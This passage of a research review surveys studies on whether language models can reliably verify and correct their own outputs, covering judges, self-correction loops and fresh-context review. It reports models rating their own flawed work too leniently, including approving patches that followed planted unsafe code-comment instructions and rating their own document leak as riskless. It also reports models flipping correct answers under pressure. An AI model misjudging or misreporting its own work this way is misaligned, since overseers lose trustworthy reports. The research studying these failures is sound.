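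Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was better at checking scores than at producing them. It gave the right score half the time, but it approved 80% of true scores and 12% of altered ones. The difference between these approval rates, called Youden's J, is 0.68. A model that knew half the scores and guessed about the rest would have a J of 0.50.

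Averaged over all three kinds of data, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised hardly more than they could recall. GPT-5.4 produced 45% of the answers and had a J of 0.46, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65% and had a J of 0.65. More reasoning did little to change this. When GPT-5.4 went from low to medium effort, its recall stayed at 45%, while the share of correct statements it approved rose from 82% to 90% and the share of wrong ones from 36% to 39%.

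Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues saw no gap between checking and producing on trivia because the models had met those facts often enough to do both equally well. This fits poorly with a model that answered only 41% of the questions. Another explanation is that the two studies used different wrong answers. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, whereas the researchers in the other study created wrong basketball scores by altering true ones. A model may easily reject a random false score but still confirm a false score it believes, and a copy with the same weights is likely to produce the false score they both believe.

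### Whether answering well predicts judging well

Developers often choose a strong problem-solver as a judge, assuming that a model that can answer a question can also judge answers to it. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Before You Judge* with eleven models on 21 tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and writing. Each model answered the questions and judged answers from three weaker models.

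The link between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to grade answers to it may be weaker than it first appears. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the others. But the questions it could answer were mostly easier, so the weaker models had often got them right too, and every judge tended to approve answers. For example, the share of answers Mistral Large 2 marked correct was about 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

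Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the partial correlation between whether a judge answered a question correctly and whether it correctly judged an answer to that question, holding constant whether the judged answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. Leniency probably explains part of why the correlations are low, because a judge that approves nearly everything will be right about correct answers whether or not it knows them.

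Improving a model's answers does not reliably improve its judgment either. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Training left the smallest model's accuracy as a judge at 46%, lowered the middle one's from 60% to 55% and raised the largest one's from 64% to 69%. Among the stronger models that Kong and colleagues tested, better provers were generally better at rejecting invalid proofs, but they could also reject valid ones over minor faults. A high score on a task is therefore some evidence that a model can spot errors in it, but weak evidence that its verdicts are reliable overall.

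### When the check repeats the error

Lin and colleagues had the judge answer each question first and then use its own answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlation between judging and answering by about 0.35 on average, and on the general-knowledge test it improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half the questions. When the judge is a copy, however, this method amounts to redoing the task and comparing answers, which gives up any easier way of checking the work and usually misses systematic errors.

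Easier checking doesn't help if both instances misunderstand the task. In the missile experiment by Ron and colleagues, a checker that shared the geometrical mistake would also measure the wrong circle, however simple the measurement.

It is hard to tell from error rates alone whether a model misses mistakes because they are its own. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models they tested. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to spot.

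Different checking methods can fail on different outputs even when they use the same model weights. Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three separate scoring methods, which raised the gap for the largest Qwen 2 model to 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method.

Confirming that a subagent's patch passes the existing tests takes one command. Showing that the patch fails on some untested input is harder because it requires finding that input, a task most models failed at in *Can Language Models Falsify?*.

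## Correcting an answer within the same conversation

The simplest way to have a model check its work is to ask it, in the same conversation, to look for mistakes in its answer and revise it. This needs no second copy. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this method *intrinsic self-correction* if the model gets no outside information, such as a test result. An orchestrator relies on it whenever it sends a patch back to the subagent with only a request to double-check.

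### Repairs and damage

In a self-correction loop, the model writes an answer, critiques it and then revises it. If the answer is wrong, the critique may miss the error, leaving it in place. The critique may instead flag a correct step, and the revision then changes that step and leaves the faulty one alone. Even if the critique identifies the real error, the revision may replace it with another. If the answer is correct, revision can't improve it, but the critique may report a fault that isn't there and lead the model to abandon it.

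These failures compound. Suppose a model notices 60% of its wrong answers when it critiques them, locates the error in three quarters of those, and fixes two thirds of the errors it locates. Each step succeeds more than half the time, but the model corrects only 30% of its wrong answers, plus a few by luck.

Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *b* the share of correct answers that it damages. Then:

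accuracy after revision = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

With *a* = 0.90, *f* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, accuracy after revision is 0.90 + 0.03 − 0.045, or 88.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points lower than before. The model is six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a correct one, but it starts with nine times as many correct answers.

Revision helps only if *a* is below *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is 85.7% in this example. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep correct answers from its ability to fix wrong ones, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats both as constant from round to round. Under that assumption, repeated revision moves accuracy towards 85.7% from either side. A model that starts at 50% reaches 62.5% after one round and 70.6% after two, while a model that starts at 90% falls with each round.

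When a model revises only the answers its critique rejects, the critique's error rates limit how many wrong answers the model can repair and how many correct ones it can damage. A lenient critique rejects few wrong answers, so it allows few repairs. A strict critique also rejects many correct answers, which revision may then make wrong.

### The experiments of 2023

Several early studies reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that in some of these studies, the experimenters compared each answer with the true one and stopped the loop once the model was right. This sets *b* to zero, so accuracy can only rise. When Huang and colleagues let the model decide when to stop, self-correction lowered accuracy.

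| Model and test | First answer | Revised, true answer decides when to stop | Revised twice, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 probably collapsed on common-sense questions because they were multiple-choice. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. Other wordings of the request did not help GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 either.

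They found a different flaw in an earlier result on a constrained writing task, where revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. The feedback prompt had explained the task more fully than the original prompt. With a more informative original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, examined whether self-correction fails at finding mistakes or at fixing them. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases.

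To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake. The model discarded the faulty step, generated a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Knowing the location helped considerably, but most wrong answers stayed wrong.

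The procedure also made up to 11% of the correct answers wrong, because reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the right result. On one task, which involved tracking objects as people swapped them, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of correct ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The percentage of correct answers made wrong is a rough estimate because each task had only 45 correct answers.

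A model may also drop a correct answer because someone questions it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested ten models on seven classification tasks in the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023). A simulated user replied to each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The challenges contained no evidence about the question, but the size of the drop varied with their wording. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?".

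All ten models changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. But its average accuracy was about 88% to begin with, so it would have lost nearly six points even if it had corrected every wrong answer it changed, and it actually lost 6.4.

### Models trained to check as they go

The models in those experiments mostly answered at once or after a short explanation. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write out long reasoning first and often question and redo steps, so much of their self-correction happens before the first answer. This improves the first answer, but a later revision then has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that it could make wrong.

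Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged each correct answer from nine reasoning models with eight messages, including "Are you sure?" and false claims of expertise. Eight of the nine were significantly steadier than GPT-4o, an older model not trained for reasoning. GPT-5.1 kept its answer throughout on 545 of 578 questions. The exception was a Claude 4.5 model, which had the highest initial accuracy but kept its answer throughout on only 317 of 664. Because the researchers challenged only correct answers, their results show how often models abandon a right answer but provide little evidence about how often they fix a wrong one.

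*Certainty robustness* (2026) covers both. After "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro dropped two correct answers and fixed seven wrong ones, which raised its total from 169 to 174. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, but GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67. In the tests by Li and colleagues, however, GPT-5.2 kept 500 of 576 correct answers through all eight challenges. Differences in the questions or the reasoning settings may explain the conflict, but an orchestrator can't predict from a model's name alone how the model will react to doubt.

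In two other 2026 studies, researchers asked models to revise their answers without the social pressure. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on several kinds of task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, including some reasoning models, on school mathematics, yes-or-no questions about a text, and causal inference. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the counts or percentages in the two studies.

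| Model and task | Study | Before | Repair rate | Damage rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | Stav and colleagues | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple-choice reasoning | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert-level questions | Stav and colleagues | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard multiple-choice reasoning | Stav and colleagues | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
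| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Zhang | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, questions about a text | Zhang | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 88.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school mathematics | Zhang | 92.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 92.2% |

The logic formulas are the same kind of easily checked puzzle that Saunders and colleagues used. On these formulas, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made almost no correct answers wrong. Stav and colleagues also found, in a broader reasoning test, that gains were larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify. However, they compared revision with a single answer, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

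Accuracy can rise even when revision makes a large share of a model's correct answers wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its correct answers to the expert-level questions, but its accuracy still improved because few of its first answers were correct. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started with far more correct answers than wrong ones, corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. Its accuracy fell slightly, even though its rate of correcting wrong answers was about eleven times its rate of spoiling correct ones. About half of its first attempts reached a limit on reasoning length, which may have affected both rates.

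Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. In a separate test on the questions about a text, all five wordings of the request to revise lowered the average accuracy of eleven models. Wordings that pressed the model to switch its answer added more errors than corrections, and a neutral request lowered accuracy the least.

One remedy is to revise selectively. Zhang trained small programs to predict whether revision was likely to help, using the first answer and measures of the model's confidence in it. Revising every answer lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on the text questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But on causal inference, the program for another Qwen model never allowed a useful revision, missing a gain of 28 points. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records do not confirm that every program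 was tested only on questions outside its training data.

### The same error in the model's own turn and in the user's

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tried to separate these explanations by placing identical errors in two positions. In one condition, the wrong answer appeared at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continued from there. In the other, the wrong answer appeared in the user's message.

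The errors came from three sets of problems. The first had 286 trivial questions with answers such as "1 + 1 is 3". The second had 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and the third had 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui then measured how often each model reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in own turn) / P(right answer | error in user's message)

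On the school problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own turn, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 97%. The average blind spot over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, so on average they recovered about a third as often when the error was in their own turn as when it was in the user's message.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Since "Wait" contains no information about the problem, the models must already have had the knowledge they needed. However, every test item contained an error, so the experiment did not test whether "Wait" would also make a model abandon correct answers, as the challenges in the FlipFlop experiment did.

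Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. These mostly show polished answers and rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. In five common collections of such examples, the median reply contained no words like "Wait" or "However" that can introduce a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics.

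Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own turn. Qwen3 32B gives the clearest comparison because the same weights can run with or without extended reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, it reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without reasoning, 79.3% with "Wait" and 89.4% with reasoning. Two copies of a model can therefore differ greatly in how well they correct themselves, depending only on their settings.

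Tsui also tested two Claude models, because Anthropic's interface let users write the start of the model's reply. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own turn. On the school problems, the figures were 97.4% and 65.5%. Both models are now several generations old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

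The large blind spot was found with errors that the experimenter inserted. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For errors a model makes itself, lack of knowledge may therefore be a larger problem than the blind spot, as one would expect if copies share the causes of their mistakes. The blind-spot test measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted in the middle of a reply, not whether it rates its own earlier turn too leniently when asked to judge it.

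Tsui also looked for the effect in the internal states of two small models. The difference between the two conditions pointed in a consistent direction across the three sets of problems. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's internal state in that direction, towards the state it has when the error is the user's, raised its recovery rate on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the models in this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism. The experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the error's position, because the two always changed together.

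### A mathematical explanation and its problems

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal account of why an error in a model's own turn is hard to correct. They describe the model's internal state after word *t* as a list of numbers *h*ₜ, and assume that each new state is the old one plus a change:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, earlier words)

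A small error in the state at one word then changes the state at the next. The matrix *J*ₜ, which contains the derivatives of *h*ₜ with respect to *h*ₜ₋₁, determines by how much. The product of these matrices over *T* words is the *error-propagation operator*, *F*, which turns an initial error δ₀ into the later error δ_T = *F*δ₀. The *spectral radius* of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which *F* stretches or shrinks certain directions.

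The paper's main theorem states that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. The proposed explanation is that an error then persists or grows and shifts the model's later predictions in its favour, so they no longer conflict with it. If ρ is below 1, the error fades, the predictions return to normal, and the model can detect the mismatch. An error in the user's message supposedly avoids the blind spot because the model reads it as input.

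Besides the additive update, the theorem assumes that the matrices *J*ₜ are bounded and that the largest eigenvalue of *F* occurs only once. A further assumption limiting the size of training steps matters only for a separate result about reinforcement learning.

The additive update probably doesn't explain how earlier words affect later ones. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, it links successive layers of computation at a single position in the text. Earlier words influence later ones through a different mechanism, attention, and a wrong word stays in the context, where the model can read it again.

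The proof has gaps even if its assumptions hold. The spectral radius describes what happens when the same matrix acts many times, but *F* acts once. A matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it makes the error (0, 1) about ten times larger in a single step. An error's effect could also fade without the model noticing the error.

A second theorem concerns words like "Wait". It defines a word's strength κ as the size of the change it causes in the internal state, divided by the sum of that change and the size of the state itself. The word is supposed to trigger a correction if and only if:

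κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

But the proof derives the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and then reverses it with a verbal argument. The first theorem predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, and Petrova and Vejsiu call it vacuous there. They test "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where its strength of 0.243 exceeds the threshold of 0.026, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value for the word to remove.

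Petrova and Vejsiu report experiments that fit the main theorem. Their estimate of ρ is above 1 for two text models with large blind spots and below 1 for two reasoning models with small ones. This is weak evidence for a cause, because there are only four models and they also differ in training. The figures are also inconsistent, since the main comparison gives these models an average blind spot of 64.5% before any intervention, but their individual rates average 35.7%. Tsui's explanation from training data has better support, because the same model's blind spot shrank after the additional training.

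## Reviewing in a fresh context compared with reviewing in the same one

A model that reviews its answer in the conversation that produced it can read everything that led to the answer. For the patch in the opening example, this would include the subagent's instructions, its reasons for changing those two files, and the fixes it tried and dropped. Some of this helps a reviewer. A reviewer can't check a requirement such as "don't change the public interface" without knowing about it, and a record of discarded fixes can keep the reviewer from proposing one again.

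The conversation can also mislead the reviewer. Its later judgments may stay too close to an early statement that was wrong, and it may stick to an answer because it gave that answer. Relevant passages also become harder to find and use as the conversation gets longer. Starting a fresh context removes the conversation and can remove the user's requirements with it, but a developer can still give those requirements to the new instance.

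### Rating an output in the model's own turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge an output more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. They asked for ratings in three formats:

- **Same turn:** the model writes the output and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the output stands in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asks for a rating.
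- **Fresh context:** the output appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an output more favourably in the same-turn or previous-turn format than in a fresh context. A preference for a certain writing style can't explain the difference, because the output is the same each time. The bias concerns ratings, unlike the blind spot that Tsui measured.

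The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In the main coding task, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated their correctness, and a benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. In a second coding task, Khullar and colleagues planted instructions in code comments to do something unsafe, such as running commands insecurely. They kept the patches in which the model had followed these instructions and asked it how risky each one was and whether to approve it. Other tasks involved phishing emails, leaks of confidential documents, multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

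Khullar and colleagues used *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The failing patch therefore got the higher rating in about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively, again counting ties as half.

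These figures describe a single model, and the paper is inconsistent about which one. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, but the caption of the matching plot describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

The ranking got worse because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. In one setting, a reviewer was five times as likely to approve a patch written to follow a planted instruction when the patch appeared as its own work. In a simulated email task, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

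AUROC measures only how well a reviewer ranks patches, so a fresh copy with an AUROC of 0.99 could still approve most of the bad ones if its bar for approval were low. The failing patches were also easier to spot than the wrong Django patches that Shen and colleagues used, which had passed their benchmark's tests.

Khullar and colleagues ran two controls to find the cause. In a fresh context, telling the model that it had written the patch, or that another model had, typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. When another model had written the patch, placing it in the rater's own turn often had no effect. In the coding tasks, the bias was therefore strongest when a model rated its own output in its own turn. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

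Developers can easily miss this bias because they often test a reviewer on a fixed set of outputs from other sources. On other models' patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so such a test would not reveal the drop to 0.89 or 0.92.

The bias also appeared in some computer-use scenarios where the model had not chosen the action. On fixed texts about ethical dilemmas, however, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the text appeared as their own. Khullar and colleagues tested short conversations, not long agent sessions, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

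### Commitment, anchors and persuasive reasons

One possible explanation is that models become committed to their earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to keep an earlier answer if they could see it, but not if they were told that another model had given it. Who the answer was attributed to made a large difference in that study but very little in the coding tasks, so the effect of attribution probably depends on the task.

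Having written a draft does not seem to make models more likely to reject good corrections to it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026), four mid-tier models wrote texts that had to obey simple rules, such as using only capital letters. A program confirmed that each draft broke a rule and that a proposed edit fixed it. Models rejected 15.3% of these edits in the conversation where they had written the draft, and 20.4% when they saw the draft in a fresh context.

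With only 85 drafts, this difference could be due to chance. The fresh reviewer was also always a different model with its own level of strictness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context. Still, the result suggests that a model reviewing in the same context has more trouble noticing an error than accepting a specific, correct fix for it.

Anchors can also come from other people or programs. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code and inspect the finished work. They added one sentence to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident either that it met all the requirements or that it did not. The sentence always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it.

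When the judge's original verdict was correct, this false note overturned it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the judge and the task. In 67% and 75% of these reversals for the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The note had far more effect when it was worded as an assertion of a fault than as a request to check for one. Placing the note in the middle of the record of the agent's work roughly halved its effect.

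A fresh context offers little protection if the review instructions already contain the expected verdict. This can happen in ordinary work. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) audited a coding workflow with a separate reviewer and found that the orchestrator's running account of the project sometimes reached the reviewer, and that one repeat review went to an instance that still had its earlier context.

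The worker's reasons can mislead a reviewer even when they contain no verdict from an authority. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation. Adding a plain justification lowered the judges' average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for correct ones.

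The explanations made judges more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. *T* rose from 76.7% to 87.4% and *F* from 57.6% to 70.3%, so the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from 1.33 to 1.24. A higher bar for approval could offset this kind of shift, but not the damage that Khullar and colleagues measured, because there the ranking itself became worse.

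Stronger judges may be less easily swayed by an answer's explanation. Two of the six proprietary models in the image study rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, while the open models accepted many more wrong answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also found that weak judges approved more answers when they could read the reasoning.

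### Long conversations

Models use information less reliably when they have more text to read. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and every one was less accurate with about 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of text than with 32,000. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy at checking claims tended to fall as the text grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, even though the text contained the evidence. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models in long searches gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context was full.

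None of these studies had a model review its own work, but a coding experiment gives some idea of how a long history can affect an agent's work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had a single agent rebuild an existing program for 8 to 12 hours, until its progress slowed. Two agents then continued separately from the same code. One resumed the old conversation, which the software condensed automatically when it grew too long. The other started with an empty context and cleared it again every three hours.

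The difference was clearest when GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding delta, a program that shows differences between files. The notes from the old conversation listed one unfinished item, syntax highlighting, and the resumed session checked nothing else for the first hour. After another six hours, it had made no progress on the tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, ran checks across many options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

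Lyu and colleagues made six such comparisons, using three programs and two models. The fresh sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six, but the final scores were close in all but the delta case. That case shows how an old conversation can narrow an agent's search for faults, but not how often this happens. Both fresh and resumed agents could also run the original program and compare its output with their own, which most reviewers can't do.

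### Cross-Context Review and its correction

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared fresh-context and same-context review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each artifact (150 in total), such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing part. The same model reviewed every artifact three times in each of four conditions.

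Song scored the reviews by *F1*, which combines the share of reported findings that match a planted error (*p*) with the share of planted errors that the review found (*r*):

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The score is high only if both shares are high. The table gives the averages from the revised version of the paper.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
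|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh subagent | Original request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper concluded that fresh review was better than all three alternatives. That conclusion relied on the first of the three runs, where fresh review scored 37.2%. In the other two runs it scored 25.0% and 23.7%, and another condition scored highest in each.

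Song later examined the records and found that in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded the run because those descriptions may not be genuine model output. The run had a low score, and including it would make fresh review's lead over a single self-review statistically significant. Without it, the lead is 1.5 points and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26).

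Fresh review remained significantly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). It also did better than the subagent that saw the request, but that difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057). Song describes the remaining same-model records as unverified, because the session that ran the experiment transcribed the results and kept no raw output.

Even the surviving result may not be due to context alone. The fresh reviewers wrote in English and the same-session reviewers in Korean, and the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean keywords. Asking for another review may also cause problems, even in a fresh context. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song added a second, entirely fresh review to the first and pooled their findings. The second review found an average of 0.43 more planted errors per artifact, but it also added 4.47 new findings that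 matched no planted error.

Planted errors are also a poor test of whether a model is committed to its own mistakes. The model had not made these errors itself, so the conversation contained no reasoning that led to them. A same-session reviewer might do worse on errors that came from its own reasoning, and this experiment could not detect that.

### What a fresh reviewer cannot see

In Song's experiment, reviewers gained nothing from seeing the original request, but a careful reader could find most of the planted errors in the artifact itself. Other errors are invisible without the conversation, and *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured how much this matters. The title refers to a workflow from Google in which one long session (the elephant) drafts a software design and new sessions (the goldfish) review it.

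Farrag took 47 public design documents and planted nine defects in each. Three were decisions missing from the document, three contradicted a requirement that only the drafting conversation mentioned, and three were visible in the document. In one contradiction, a developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes. Someone reading only the document can't know this is wrong. The same Claude Opus model reviewed each design in new sessions, either with a scripted drafting conversation or with the document alone.

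| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Defect visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low by design, because Farrag discarded conflicts that a reviewer could detect from the document. The missing decisions are more informative, since a reviewer can sometimes notice a gap from the document alone. For example, if a design requires event logging but doesn't specify how tests should avoid writing to disk, even a reviewer who missed the discussion may ask about it.

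More fresh reviews did not make up for the lack of the conversation. Two document-only reviews overlooked 140 missing decisions. A third such review found 11 of them, while a reviewer with the conversation found 121. Google's full five-stage review, also without the conversation, took five times as long as a single review and found slightly fewer defects overall.

The conversation did not measurably reduce the reviewer's detection of visible defects, and lengthening it from about 2,000 words to about 10,000 made no clear difference to the detection of missing decisions. These results are consistent with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found that self-attribution bias was usually weak for work by others. The prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own, but the reviewer had not written the design. The scripted conversation also stated each agreement once and clearly, whereas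 real discussions contain reversals and dead ends.

All these detection rates are probably higher than they would be for natural defects. Farrag also tested 11 documents with a real defect that their developers later corrected. The reviewer with a conversation found three of these defects, and the document-only reviewer found four.

Code reviewers who see only a patch also overlook omissions, according to *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), because the patch doesn't show what should have changed. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of nine real omissions from the patch alone, and a small Llama model caught none. Adding the full record of the agent's work did not solve the problem. One Qwen model given that record caught only 17%.

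Telling the reviewer exactly what was missing worked much better, raising GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53% to 100% and the small Llama model's from 7% to 100% in a test with 15 artificial omissions. In practice, though, someone would already have to know what was missing. A list of the user's requirements might work instead, since the reviewer could check the patch against each one. Farrag suggests a similar record of decisions but did not test whether it would stay accurate as requirements change.

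A fresh reviewer may also need information that never appeared in the worker's conversation. *VulContextBench* (2026) collected 111 code changes that had introduced security flaws. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the change, and in 75.1% when it also saw the relevant parts of the surrounding code. A fresh reviewer can read the whole code base without seeing the worker's conversation.

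### Errors that a clean context leaves in place

Fresh copies have the same weights as the worker, so they tend to miss the same things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reused the records of the earlier experiment to compare which errors different reviews had found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 59.9% between a fresh review and a same-session review, 52.2% between two fresh reviews, and 61.8% between two same-session reviews. Changing the context had no clear effect on which errors the model found, although the comparison again depends on planted errors and unverified records.

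Hiding the author does not remove this problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to medical questions about images in fresh contexts, without telling them which model had written each answer. The models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, and the gap was smaller for correct answers. A model that misreads a scan while answering will probably misread it again while checking.

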